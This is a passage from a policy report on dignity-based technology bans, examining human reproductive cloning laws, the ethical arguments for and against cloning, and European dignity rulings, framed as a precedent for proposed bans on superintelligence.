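# Dignity-based bans on technology, from human cloning to superintelligence

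## What makes a ban dignity-based and permanent

A dignity-based ban on a technology prohibits an act on the stated ground that it violates human dignity, the worth every person has as a human being. Because the ban does not rest on a prediction of injury, proof that the act is safe would not lift it. The leading example is the ban on reproductive cloning, the making of a child with the same nuclear genes as an existing or earlier person. Governments have also appealed to dignity when outlawing the sale of organs, commercial surrogacy and certain research on embryos. Some of these bans have lasted for decades. Legislatures have loosened others, people have evaded them by paying illegally or going abroad, and a few were never legally binding.

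People who want to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) cite human cloning as a precedent. Dozens of countries outlawed cloning before anyone had cloned a person, partly for moral reasons that would still apply however much the technique improved. Supporters of a ban argue that legislators could treat superintelligence the same way, and bills introduced in the United States and the United Kingdom in September 2026 have made that a practical question.

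### Cloning by nuclear transfer

Nearly every cell in an animal's body carries a full set of genes in its nucleus, but a specialised cell, such as a liver or skin cell, uses only some of them. Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland created Dolly the sheep by taking a specialised cell from an adult ewe and getting its nucleus to behave like that of a newly fertilised egg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cloning* explains that this disproved biologists' long-held belief that specialisation was irreversible.

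The technique is called somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or sperm. The researcher takes an egg from a female and removes its nucleus, which holds most of the egg's DNA, then replaces it with the nucleus of a somatic cell from the animal to be copied. Chemicals or an electric current start the egg dividing, as fertilisation normally would. The embryo grows in a dish for a few days before the researcher transfers it to the womb of another female, who carries it to birth.

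Dolly's egg came from a Blackface ewe and her nucleus from the mammary gland of a six-year-old Finn Dorset, a white-faced breed. Dolly had a white face too. Her DNA did not perfectly match the Finn Dorset's, because the egg also contributed the small amount of DNA in its mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The method was very inefficient. Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* reports that it took 277 nuclear transfers to produce one viable lamb, a figure that dominated the early debate. Only 29 of the 277 grew into embryos that the team could transfer to a womb.

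Research cloning begins the same way but stops earlier, and the cloned embryo never enters a womb. At about five days, when the embryo has between 125 and 225 cells, the researcher takes it apart to obtain stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue and would closely match the person who supplied the nucleus. Because this destroys the embryo, some people object to research cloning more strongly than to reproductive cloning. Others see nothing wrong with it.

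Because cloning for birth and cloning for research share their first steps, a legislature has to decide whether to forbid the creation of any cloned embryo, which stops both practices, or only its transfer to a womb, which still allows research. *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics to President George W. Bush, argued that a ban on transfer alone would be hard to enforce. Doctor-patient confidentiality would hide the transfer, and once a pregnancy had begun, the state would have no remedy short of a forced abortion. Such a law would also make it a crime to keep a certain class of embryos alive. A ban on creation, however, would end research that most scientists and patient groups wanted.

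### A test for the ground of a ban

The stated reason for a risk-based ban is expected harm, so enough evidence of safety would remove that reason. A dignity-based ban would survive even proof that the act is safe.

The test works properly only when "safe" means that the act injures nobody, in body or mind. If the word covers only bodily injury, the worry that cloned children would grow up unhappy can be mistaken for a moral objection that research could not answer. That worry is a prediction, and it would lapse if psychologists studied cloned children and found them as contented as anyone else, which they could in principle do. The dignity objection proper remains even when nobody is injured, for instance that it is wrong to manufacture a person to a chosen design even if the person never minds.

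How long a ban lasts is a separate matter from why it exists. Legislators could forbid something for ten years on grounds of dignity, or permanently because they think it dangerous. A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, though a legislature may still repeal it. A moratorium ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. If a moratorium has an expiry date, opponents of the technology must win a new vote to keep the prohibition, whereas a permanent ban stays in force unless supporters of the technology win a vote to end it.

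### Three American proposals

Within days of the news about Dolly in February 1997, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for attempts to clone a human and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of outside advisers, ninety days to report on the law and ethics. In its *Recommendations of the Commission*, issued that June, the panel agreed on safety grounds that any attempt to create a child by nuclear transfer was morally unacceptable "at this time". It asked Congress for a federal ban with a sunset clause, so that the ban would expire after three to five years unless legislators renewed it. An oversight body would report on the science and ethics before the ban expired.

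This was a risk-based moratorium. The commissioners also discussed other objections, including damage to a child's sense of individuality and the danger that people would come to treat others as objects. They thought these concerns might justify a ban later, but left it "an open question" whether the country should eventually permit cloning or prohibit it for good. If the ban ended, they said, cloning should go through research trials with independent review and informed consent, as any new treatment would.

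Clinton sent Congress a bill on these lines with his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997). In draft text from the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council, the prohibition expires after five years, with a new report from the commission due about six months before. Critics saw the expiry clause as a way of waiting out public anger. The ETC Group, a technology watchdog then known as RAFI, said in a statement that "A five year ban is no ban at all" and expected the embargo to end about when commercial cloning became possible. Congress did not pass the bill, or any of the others that followed Dolly, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

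Five years later the President's Council on Bioethics, led by the physician and ethicist Leon Kass, considered the same question and reached a different conclusion. It agreed with the earlier commission that cloning a child was unsafe. In experiments on six mammalian species, more than 89 percent of the cloned embryos transferred to a womb did not survive to birth, and in one cattle study nearly a third of the pregnant cows died of complications. But the Council also argued, as the commission had not, that nobody can learn whether human cloning is safe without trying it on a child, who cannot consent and who bears most of the risk. Animal results would not settle the matter, because the same technique succeeds at different rates in different species. The experiments needed to lift a safety-based ban would therefore always be unethical.

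If this argument works, a ban can rest entirely on risk and still have no foreseeable end. The Council admitted that in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was a precedent against it. People had raised the same objection to IVF, doctors went ahead, and the objection now strikes most people as beside the point. Members replied that a lucky outcome did not make the first IVF attempts ethical, and that IVF starts a natural process whereas cloning has to reprogram an adult cell. The second reply is a claim about biology, and it has weakened with time. In 2002 nobody had cloned a primate, but researchers have since cloned macaque monkeys.

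Members of the Council conceded that safety might become "a vanishing objection" if others perfected the technique regardless, and that many people would still object to cloning. They listed five further concerns: the child's identity, the manufacture of children, a new eugenics, confused family relations and the effects on society. By the stricter version of the test, several of these are forecasts, and the Council itself called them speculative because it lacked evidence. The concern about manufacture is different because no safety trial could answer it. Members argued that parents who beget a child receive someone who came into the world as they did and is their equal in dignity, while the things people make exist for purposes set by the maker. They added that a person can suffer an injustice "quite apart from any experienced harm".

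The Council's own concessions show where the argument is open to dispute. Members granted that cloning might be defensible in exceptional cases, such as a couple trying to avoid passing on a genetic disease. They still wanted no exceptions, and compared the case to a brother and sister who were separated at birth and fall in love without knowing they are related. Sympathy for the siblings, they argued, would not lead a society to give up its rule against incest. A dignity-based ban of this kind requires that the practice be wrong enough to justify a rule without exceptions, even if some instances of it are not wrong. That is a judgment about policy as well as dignity.

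All seventeen members who took a position wanted a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. When research cloning was considered by itself, seven would have permitted it with regulation, three wanted a moratorium and seven wanted a ban. The Council voted ten to seven to recommend a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Some of the ten thought it could never be ethical and accepted a moratorium to gain time to persuade the country. Others wanted time to build a regulatory system. Support for a moratorium is therefore poor evidence that a person's objections are only temporary.

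Under the majority's suggested statute, creating a cloned embryo would be unlawful "for four years from the date of the enactment", while creating one and transferring it to a womb would be unlawful with no time limit. Members also gave a tactical reason for making the ban on reproductive cloning permanent. They argued that a pause might waste the country's best chance to outlaw the practice before it occurred, and would imply that it could one day be acceptable. The Council recorded the opposing argument that a permanent ban may be hard to undo if it later looks mistaken.

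*Cloning Mice and Men* (Kwok, Gates and colleagues, 2010) made a third proposal, calling for laws that forbid reproductive cloning by any method. The paper came from a group of scientists and ethicists, mostly at the University of California, San Francisco, led by Bernard Lo. By 2009 several teams had in effect cloned mice without nuclear transfer. They turned ordinary mouse cells back into stem cells and injected them into embryos with twice the normal number of chromosomes. Such embryos can form a placenta but not a live animal, so the resulting pup came wholly from the injected cells. Existing laws that forbid only nuclear transfer would not cover this method.

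*Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* (Reynolds, 2010) quotes the group's view that the ban should last indefinitely, "until there is persuasive evidence of safety and also societal agreement" that cloning is acceptable, and should not end merely because nobody renewed it. That last condition removes the weakness critics had found in the 1997 bill. But the group took no position on whether cloning would be acceptable if it were safe.

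The proposal shows a limit of the safety test. Lo's ban would survive proof of safety, since public agreement would still be missing, but its terms don't depend on cloning violating dignity. It is a moratorium with two conditions, one about risk and one about democratic consent. *U.S. Policy Makers Should Ban Human Reproductive Cloning*, from a National Academies panel, had combined similar conditions in 2002, with a review within five years. A ban that fails the safety test is risk-based, but whether a ban that passes is dignity-based depends on its stated reason.

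### Mixed grounds

Legislators seldom separate concerns about safety from concerns about dignity. The Canadian bill that the President's Council on Bioethics examined in 2002 prohibited all human cloning as part of a larger scheme, whose aims included protecting the health and safety of Canadians, human individuality and the integrity of the human genome. President Barack Obama also combined the two concerns when he called reproductive cloning "dangerous, profoundly wrong", in remarks that the Center for Genetics and Society's *Time for the US to Ban Human Reproductive Cloning* quotes with approval.

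The obvious political reason for this is that people who disagree about embryos, families and God can all agree that nobody should risk producing a badly deformed child. But we can't tell from the votes for a mixed ban how many supporters would stay if the danger went away. This report classifies a mixed ban as dignity-based when its text or official justification gives dignity as a reason that could stand alone, even though the ban might not keep its majority once the technology was safe. For human cloning, that has not yet been tested.

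### Four outcomes

A ban has held if it still forbids what it originally forbade and there is no good evidence that people break it. Saying that a ban has held does not explain why, since it may deter people or hardly anyone may want or be able to break it.

A ban erodes when exceptions, redefinitions or amendments loosen it while its principle stays on the books. A legislature would erode its ban on creating embryos for research, for example, if it licensed the practice for certain diseases but continued to condemn it. Evasion means obtaining the banned thing unlawfully at home or lawfully abroad, and it can happen without any change in the law. A symbolic ban is a non-binding declaration or an unenforced law.

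The categories can overlap. Widespread evasion may lead a legislature to relax a rule, and a ban may hold inside a country whose citizens routinely travel to escape it. Erosion shows up in the text of the law, while evidence of evasion comes from the records of courts, clinics and border crossings, which are usually much less complete.

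## Human dignity as a ground for legal prohibition

A dignity-based ban depends on the claim that an act violates dignity, but the word has several meanings. Depending on which is used, dignity supports either a ban on cloning, even if trials showed it was safe, or an infertile person's right to clone.

### Senses of dignity

Most later writers on dignity start from Immanuel Kant's claim, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a person has no equivalent, and so has a worth that nobody may trade against other goods. Kant based this worth on autonomy, the capacity to work out what is right and act on it. His practical rule is that people must treat humanity, in themselves as well as in others, always as an end and never merely as a means.

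Two parts of Kant's rule matter for bans. "Merely" allows ordinary dealings, since a passenger who uses a bus driver to get to work does the driver no wrong. "In yourself" means that people can violate their own dignity, even by a free choice that hurts nobody else. For example, Kant thought it was wrong to sell a tooth for transplant into someone else's mouth.

After 1945 dignity became a legal status. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, and the German Basic Law of 1949 opens with the same idea. Everyone holds this status to the same degree, whatever their talents or conduct. The Declaration does not explain where this status comes from. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a UNESCO inquiry into the basis of human rights, reported that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list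 of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), the British legal theorists Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword distinguished two ways lawyers use the word "dignity". Dignity as empowerment is the source of a person's right to choose, and a state violates it by coercing people. Dignity as constraint limits what people may choose, even for themselves. They preferred the first conception, which they found behind the post-war human rights treaties, to the second, which they found behind much of the newer law on biotechnology.

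Reproductive cloning involves both dignity as empowerment and dignity as constraint, because the person who chooses it is not the person it creates. Opponents who defend the future child's freedom against the parents are appealing to dignity as empowerment, while those who think nobody may make a child this way, even one who turns out free and contented, are appealing to dignity as constraint. Opponents often switch between the two arguments without saying so.

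### The argument against cloning

The dignity argument against reproductive cloning has three premises:

1. Cloning makes a child to a design that someone else has chosen.
2. Making a child this way treats a person as a product, or fixes an unequal relation between the maker and the child.
3. The law should forbid such treatment whatever the benefit.

The best-known version comes from *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), which Leon Kass wrote before he led the President's Council on Bioethics. It begins with most people's disgust at the idea of cloning a person. Kass admitted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. But he thought that in crucial cases disgust expresses wisdom that people cannot fully explain through reason. His main example was incest between father and daughter, which people would still condemn even if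 both consented and there were no genetic risk. On this view, widespread disgust is evidence of a wrong, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to permit the act.

Disgust alone is a weak basis for a criminal law, as the precedent of IVF suggests. In the rest of his essay, Kass tries to give the reasons behind it.

#### A chosen design

Kass argued that chance settles which of a couple's genes their child receives when they conceive, whereas people who clone select the entire genome beforehand, and that genome "has already lived". Cloning gives them less detailed control than gene editing, because they can only copy an existing person. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which restates and updates the Council's case, points out that copying may still suit ambitious parents better. Intelligence depends on a great many genes, and in one study several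 of them each had an effect of about 0.3 IQ points. Editing a few would have almost no effect, but parents could copy a brilliant person without knowing which genes matter.

The usual objection is that identical twins share a genome and nobody thinks this injures their dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that doctors and patients accept IVF although it makes twins more likely. Twins also grow into different people, which shows that a genome does not determine who someone becomes. A cloned child would probably differ from the donor more than twins differ from each other, because the two would have developed in different wombs and grown up in different decades.

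Kass's side can fairly answer that nobody chose the twins' genome and that neither twin has to grow up after the other. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1970s that a clone would lose what he called a right to ignorance, because the clone and other people would know too much about him for him to become himself freely.

Identical twins show that copying a genome is not in itself an affront to human dignity, but they leave open whether choosing a person's genome is. Hans Jonas's reply is partly a prediction about how clones would feel.

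Kass also accused cloning's defenders of inconsistency. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin had told the National Bioethics Advisory Commission in 1997 that no adult should be cloned without consent. Kass asked what the donor could object to if genes do not make the person. One answer is that people can object to a company using their photograph without believing they are the photograph. Kass is right that people care who controls their genome, but children have no say in this, whether or not they are cloned.

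#### A product, or a subordinate

In this essay Kass drew the contrast between begetting and making that the Council later used. Kass argued that a maker stands above the thing made, however good it is. Kass called cloning a form of despotism, sometimes mild and benevolent, because one person controls another through their will.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a more political version of this argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). Citizens of a democracy have to see one another as equals who direct their own lives. Habermas thought they can do so partly because nobody decided what their bodies would be like. If one person selects another's genome, the two can never reverse roles. The child cannot later argue with that decision the way adolescents usually argue with their upbringing. Habermas made an exception for preventing grave disease, because we can presume that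 the future person would agree.

Critics reply that upbringing can be just as permanent. Parents choose a child's first language and early schooling, and the philosopher Dan Brock argued that children still have enough decisions left to be autonomous. An ordinary child cannot revise its genome either. The inequality that worries Habermas therefore depends on another person having chosen the genome. The law could give a clone the same vote and rights as everyone else, but it could not undo that choice.

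A harder objection is that the cloned child would not otherwise exist. The parents would have had a different child or none, so if the clone's life is worth living, it is difficult to say how cloning made that child worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Kass dismissed it as cleverness, arguing that parents can plainly wrong a child in conceiving it, for instance by passing on the AIDS virus. But that child is injured, and the dignity argument requires an example of someone who is wronged without being injured.

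In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery. The couple act wrongly even if the slave's life is worth living and the child would not otherwise have existed. So it is possible to wrong someone you have given a worthwhile life. The example may not show that cloning wrongs the child, because a cloned child would be free, while a slave remains in someone's power after birth.

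The British philosopher John Harris, a leading defender of cloning, observed that people have children to strengthen a marriage, carry on a family name or provide support in old age. Few object as long as the parents also value the child for its own sake, which satisfies Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means. Kass answered that most parents have hopes for their children, while "cloning parents will have expectations". This prediction may be wrong about an infertile couple who simply want a genetically related child. If cloning is despotic even when the parents expect nothing, the argument rests entirely on the claim that selecting someone's genome is a way of ruling over them.

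#### Forbidden whatever the benefit

Even if cloning wrongs the child, a legislature needs a reason to ban it without exceptions. Kass argued that communities already forbid polygamy and the sale of babies without violating anyone's right to reproduce. He also thought that a right to have the child of one's choice would have no limit and would eventually permit the full genetic design of children.

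The law professor Judith Daar took the opposite view in *The Prospect of Human Cloning*, arguing that if cloning proved safe and effective, it would count as a form of reproduction, and a ban would infringe a liberty that the US Constitution protects. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, doubted that a right to a genetically related child exists. If a sterile man's identical twin fathered a child with the man's wife, the child would be as closely related to the man genetically as a child of his own, but hardly anyone would say that this satisfied his right to reproduce.

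George Annas and his co-authors, all health lawyers, argued that people have equal dignity and rights because they share a common humanity, so a technique that could alter the species threatens the basis of those rights. They held that no scientist or company may decide for everyone to use such a technique. They feared that cloning would lead to genetic modification and then to a separate "posthuman" species, and that one species would enslave or exterminate the other.

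Much of this argument is about risk. Copying an existing genome adds nothing new to the species, so the argument applies to cloning only as a first step towards something else. Annas and colleagues also thought the safety problems were enough to justify a treaty, so their ban rests on risk as well as dignity. The dignity component is not absolute, since they conceded that cloning might save humanity if a catastrophe left everyone sterile.

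In 2025, the Finnish philosophers Tuija Takala and Matti Häyry tested the case against cloning more strictly. They considered only "pure" cloning, meaning nuclear transfer without genetic changes, and for much of the analysis assumed that it was safe. In their central example, a couple whose newborn has died want to clone the infant because they cannot have another child by any other known method. Takala and Häyry concluded that if the objections that survive in such a case justify rejecting cloning, they also justify rejecting all human reproduction, because ordinary parents also create children without their consent and for reasons of their own.

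Takala and Häyry accepted that conclusion. Most readers will find it absurd, and may decide instead that safe cloning is permissible. Kass could avoid both results by arguing that the cases differ, because ordinary parents accept whatever child they get. His argument for a ban then depends on whether that acceptance matters enough for the criminal law to enforce it.

### Whether dignity adds anything

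Macklin made a more general attack in a 2003 editorial, *Dignity Is a Useless Concept*. She argued that appeals to dignity either repeat medical ethics' existing principle of respect for persons and their autonomy or add a slogan. In her view, that principle already explains why doctors need informed consent and why the Nazi experiments were atrocities.

The psychologist Steven Pinker developed the attack in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, a New Republic review of a volume on dignity from the President's Council. He found that its contributors contradicted one another about whether slavery takes away a person's dignity or nothing can, and about whether people earn dignity by effort or all have it in full. He added that ideas of dignity vary between cultures, that people readily give up dignity for other goods, for example by having a colonoscopy, and that despots use dignity to justify repression.

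Some of these contradictions disappear once the different senses of dignity are separated. A slave has the same worth as anyone else, and slavery is wrong because it treats the slave as though this were not so. The colonoscopy patient loses composure, which is not what Kant or the Universal Declaration meant by dignity. A version of Pinker's complaint still holds, however. Anyone who appeals to dignity has to say which sense they mean and show that the act violates dignity in that sense.

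Macklin's objection that dignity is redundant is strongest against dignity as empowerment, which overlaps heavily with autonomy. Dignity as constraint is not redundant, since it can forbid what autonomous adults have freely chosen, but overriding those choices is hard to justify.

Harris asked whose dignity official bodies mean when they condemn cloning as contrary to dignity, and how cloning attacks it. He thought Kant's rule was too loose to answer these questions. Read strictly, it would forbid blood transfusions, because patients use the blood of anonymous donors without thinking of them as people. A Kantian can reply that the donors agreed. A cloned child cannot agree to being created, but neither can any other child. The New Atlantis objects to Harris's support for genetic enhancement, treating it as a revival of eugenics in which a child's biological properties dominate its conception.

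### Dwarf-throwing and a laser game

In two European cases, courts applied dignity as constraint to consenting adults. One involved Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism who began performing in dwarf-tossing events in July 1991. IOL's *UN cuts short dwarf's war on tossing law* reports that paying customers competed to throw a dwarf the farthest onto a mattress. The dwarf wore a crash helmet, padding and a harness with handles. The French Interior Ministry told local authorities to clamp down, and the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a performance.

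France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the ban in 1995. It ruled that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have a duty to protect. The ban stood even though the organisers had taken safety precautions and Wackenheim took part freely and for pay. It therefore meets the test for a dignity-based ban.

Wackenheim complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. He argued that the ban itself offended his dignity, since dignity consists in having a job. *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* emphasises that he, not the club's owner, brought the challenge. In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the committee rejected his claim of discrimination, reasoning that the ban applied only to dwarfs because only they were likely to be thrown.

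The second case concerned Omega, a company that ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn where players fired laser guns at sensors on one another's jackets. In 1994 the local authority banned games of "playing at killing" people as an affront to human dignity. A British firm supplied the equipment, and such games were lawful in Britain, so Omega argued that the ban unlawfully restricted trade within Europe. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled for the authority. It held that a member state could restrict trade to protect dignity even if other states did not share its conception of dignity. It also found the ban proportionate, because it covered only the version of the game with human targets.

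What dignity protected is clearer in Wackenheim's case than in Omega's. Spectators who watch a man being thrown for fun might come to treat other people with dwarfism as objects. Pinker considered this possibility and replied that a restrictive law would need evidence for it. The French court did not ask for such evidence, which would have made harm to third parties the basis for the ban. In Omega's laser game, all the players had the same role and nobody was singled out for humiliation. The German authorities objected to the attitude the game encouraged towards killing, an objection that might also cover paintball.

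Both rulings allow, but do not require, a state to ban a harmless, consensual act on grounds of dignity. A ban on cloning is easier to justify in one respect, because cloning creates a person who has not consented. But having a child matters far more to most people than a bar game does, so a legislature needs a stronger reason to forbid a way of having one.

### What vagueness does to a ban

Leaving dignity undefined makes agreement easier. UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) names reproductive cloning as an example of practices "contrary to human dignity" that states should not permit. Governments could endorse that sentence for religious, Kantian or other reasons without settling which was correct. Daar points out that the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which had to publish its reasoning the same year, could agree only on safety as an objection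 to cloning.

The disagreement over why cloning is wrong affects how officials apply a ban. If cloning is wrong because it copies a genome, the ban should also cover splitting an embryo to make twins. If it is wrong because someone chooses the child's genome, embryo splitting may be acceptable but genetic enhancement is not. If it is wrong because it is reproduction without two genetic parents, the ban should also cover growing a child from an unfertilised egg. Kass objected to cloning on all of these grounds, so a regulator could not learn from his essay which of them should decide a new case.

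Even the last of these grounds is disputed. Annas had told a Senate committee that a clone would be the first human with a single genetic parent. The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered that a clone's chromosomes come from the donor's mother and father, which makes the donor the clone's older sibling. Annas replied that, on this view, parents could clone their grown children without asking them.

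Vagueness is most serious in criminal law, where people need to know beforehand what they may not do. Neither Wackenheim nor Omega had broken a statute that named their activity. Officials used general powers to protect public order, and treated protecting dignity as part of that. The UN committee acknowledged that other activities that were still lawful might be banned on similar grounds.

Legislators can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the prohibited act and mentioning dignity only in the preamble. The draft treaty from Annas and colleagues appeals to human dignity in its preamble, and its second article would have states prohibit the use of nuclear transfer "or any other cloning technique" to start a pregnancy. The ban clearly covers nuclear transfer. For a newer method, a court would have to decide what counts as cloning, and might have to consult the preamble to see why cloning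 was considered wrong.

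## National bans on reproductive cloning and whether they have held

Dozens of countries prohibit reproductive cloning, but published counts differ. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated web page, counts about 46 and names 31 of them, without explaining its method. In 2010 Reynolds put the number at about 60. The New Atlantis reports that by 2005 more than 30 countries had also banned research cloning.

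*Variations and voids*, published in 2004, is an older survey but has the clearest method. It examined thirty countries, using statutes in the original or in translation, other published sources and personal correspondence. Twenty-three had national legislation. China, one of the other seven, banned reproductive cloning by ministerial regulation. An Austrian statute of 1992, which predates Dolly the sheep, ruled it out only by implication. Totals of national bans will differ depending on whether they include cases like these. None of the figures describes the law in 2026.

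### Britain, France and Japan

| Law | Prohibited act | Stated ground | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2000 | Transferring a cloned embryo, or certain human-animal embryos, to a human or animal womb | Human dignity, safety and public order | 10 years' prison, a fine of ¥10 million, or both |
| UK, 2001 | Placing in a woman a human embryo created otherwise than by fertilisation | None in the text; ministers called cloning unsafe and unethical | 10 years' prison, a fine, or both |
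| France, 2004 | Any intervention meant to produce a child genetically identical to another person, living or dead | Crime against the human species | 30 years' prison and €7.5 million; life for organised preparation |
| UK, 2008 | Placing in a woman any embryo other than a "permitted" one | None in the text | 10 years' prison, a fine, or both |

Of these bans, Japan's is the most plainly based on dignity. Article 1 of the *Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques* (2000, Japanese Law Translation) lists the preservation of human dignity before safety and public order.

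French legislators put reproductive cloning in a new category of offence, placed directly after crimes against humanity in the Penal Code, with the same maximum sentence as murder. The legal department of Paris's public hospitals, in AP-HP's *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004* (2005), took the penalties as a sign that legislators refused ever to accept reproductive cloning. Anyone who lets their cells be taken for reproductive cloning faces up to ten years in prison. That offence also covers French citizens and residents who do this abroad, according to French Business Law's *Article L2163-2*.

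Even promoting cloning is a crime in France. One deputy in the National Assembly asked how the government would apply this to sects whose doctrines include cloning. French law classes reproductive cloning as a crime against the human species, which puts the ban closer to the argument of Annas and colleagues than to Kass's concern for the individual child. The 2004 law mentions dignity elsewhere, in a rule against patenting inventions whose commercial use would violate it. France's ban is therefore dignity-based only on a fairly broad reading.

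British ministers objected to reproductive cloning in vaguer terms. In January 2001 the government told Parliament that it was "ethically unacceptable", according to Hansard (2001), the official record of debates. In a Lords debate that November, also recorded in Hansard, the junior health minister Lord Hunt called it "both an unsafe and an unethical procedure".

 Neither statement mentions dignity. The British ban has a moral ground as well as a safety one, but not clearly a dignity-based one.

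Parliament passed the 2001 Act in response to a lawsuit. Until then Britain had relied on its fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to refuse a licence to anyone who wanted to clone a person. The regulator's powers came from a 1990 Act that covered live human embryos "where fertilisation is complete". The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group that opposed all cloning, argued that this wording left out embryos made by nuclear transfer, which involves no fertilisation. The High Court agreed on 15 November 2001, which temporarily made it lawful to clone a person in Britain without a licence.

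Parliament closed the legal gap in nineteen days. Ministers said they could not wait for an appeal because people from overseas had announced plans to clone in Britain and an American company had just reported making cloned human embryos. Baroness Knight, who opposed cloning but thought the bill hasty, complained that Parliament was using its full weight against one Italian scientist.

The drafters of the British ban avoided the word "cloning" because, as the health minister Hazel Blears explained in the Commons debate (Hansard, *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*), the ban should also cover techniques that scientists then considered impossible. But it applied only to placing an embryo in a woman. Members of both houses pointed out that it did not cover animal or artificial wombs, and that a British laboratory could still export cloned embryos.

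The government won its appeal in January 2002 (Hansard, 2002), and the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed the result in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). Lord Steyn reasoned that courts should normally treat a statute as "always speaking", which lets them apply its words to later conditions. The 1990 Act again covered cloned embryos, so anyone making one needed a licence.

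In 2008 Parliament replaced the emergency Act with a rule that doctors may place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman, meaning one formed from an ordinary egg and sperm, with no altered DNA and no added cells. According to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008), this excludes clones, genetically modified embryos and embryos made from artificial eggs or sperm. The rule would also have blocked techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, so the Act lets ministers make an exception for them.

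### Definitions tied to one technique

The High Court's ruling shows how a definition can fail when scientists find another way to make an embryo. American bills can fail in the same way. A 2013 House bill defined human cloning as somatic cell nuclear transfer, so it would not have covered the stem-cell method used on mice.

Canada's 2004 statute is broader: "No person shall knowingly create a human clone by using any technique". It defines a clone as an embryo whose full set of chromosomes comes from a single human being, foetus or embryo. The New Atlantis points out that the ban covers splitting an embryo to make twins.

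Soon after Japan's cloning law passed, Nudeshima (2001) noted in *Human Cloning Legislation in Japan* that people regarded it as a ban on reproductive cloning, although its criminal ban left out some embryo transfers. The ban covers embryos cloned from somatic cells, which could copy an adult. It doesn't cover embryos made by splitting or with a nucleus from another embryo, even though both methods can produce genetically identical children. Government guidelines regulate these instead, and disobeying a minister's order under them carries at most a year in prison.

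A definition based on the result also has a weakness. The French offence requires a child "genetically identical" to someone else, but a clone made with another woman's egg has different mitochondrial DNA, so a defendant could argue that the child is not identical. Lo's group avoided this by proposing to ban the transfer, to any human or animal womb, of an entity "nearly identical genetically" to a person who exists or has existed. A court would still have to decide what counts as "nearly identical".

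### The United States without a federal ban

Congress has never passed a ban on human cloning, mainly because members could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2015, The New Atlantis counted seven states that banned all human cloning and ten, including California, that banned only cloning to produce children. More than half of the states had no law on the subject. One of these was Oregon, where Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

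The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over reproductive cloning in a 1998 letter. It said that researchers would need its permission to create a human being by cloning, and that it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". Its position is therefore based on risk. The letter went only to the boards that review research at universities and medical centres, and The New Atlantis reports no follow-up action.

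### Claimed clones

Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned person in any country, though several people have said they had produced one or were about to.

Richard Seed, an American physicist, announced in the late 1990s that he would clone a human before legislators could ban it. The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori said in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone, and in 2009 that he had helped produce three cloned children. Panayiotis Zavos, a Kentucky fertility specialist who had once worked with Antinori, said he had transferred cloned embryos to several women, but no births resulted. In December 2002, Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, but it never supplied the genetic tests it had promised. The company was linked to the Raelians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created human life.

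A cheap DNA comparison between child and donor would have settled any claim of a cloned birth. The lack of a verified case does not prove that no clone exists, because a family might refuse testing to protect a child's privacy, and a clone raised in secret would look like anyone else. But people selling a cloning service had strong reason to provide proof and could have arranged an anonymous test, and none did. *The Father of Human Cloning Speaks Out* (Vaughn, 2026) still gives Zavos that title.

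People also use the word "clone" more loosely. In July 2026 the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said he had cloned himself "as a newborn". Landymore (2026) explains in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* that the claim referred to a dish of stem cells made by reprogramming adult cells.

Journalists were often as confident as the would-be cloners. In a 2024 essay, the writer Dave Karpf collected predictions from the technology magazine WIRED, made between 1997 and 2002, that human cloning was on its way. The magazine's March 1998 cover featured a fictional cloned girl born in 1999. Seed wrote in the same issue that cloning was inevitable because "If I don't do it, someone else will". In February 2001, WIRED predicted on its cover that someone would clone a human within twelve months. The accompanying article quoted Michael Bishop, president of the animal-cloning company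 Infigen, who had no doubt that people were already doing it, since it was "too bloody easy".

### Why there are no known clones

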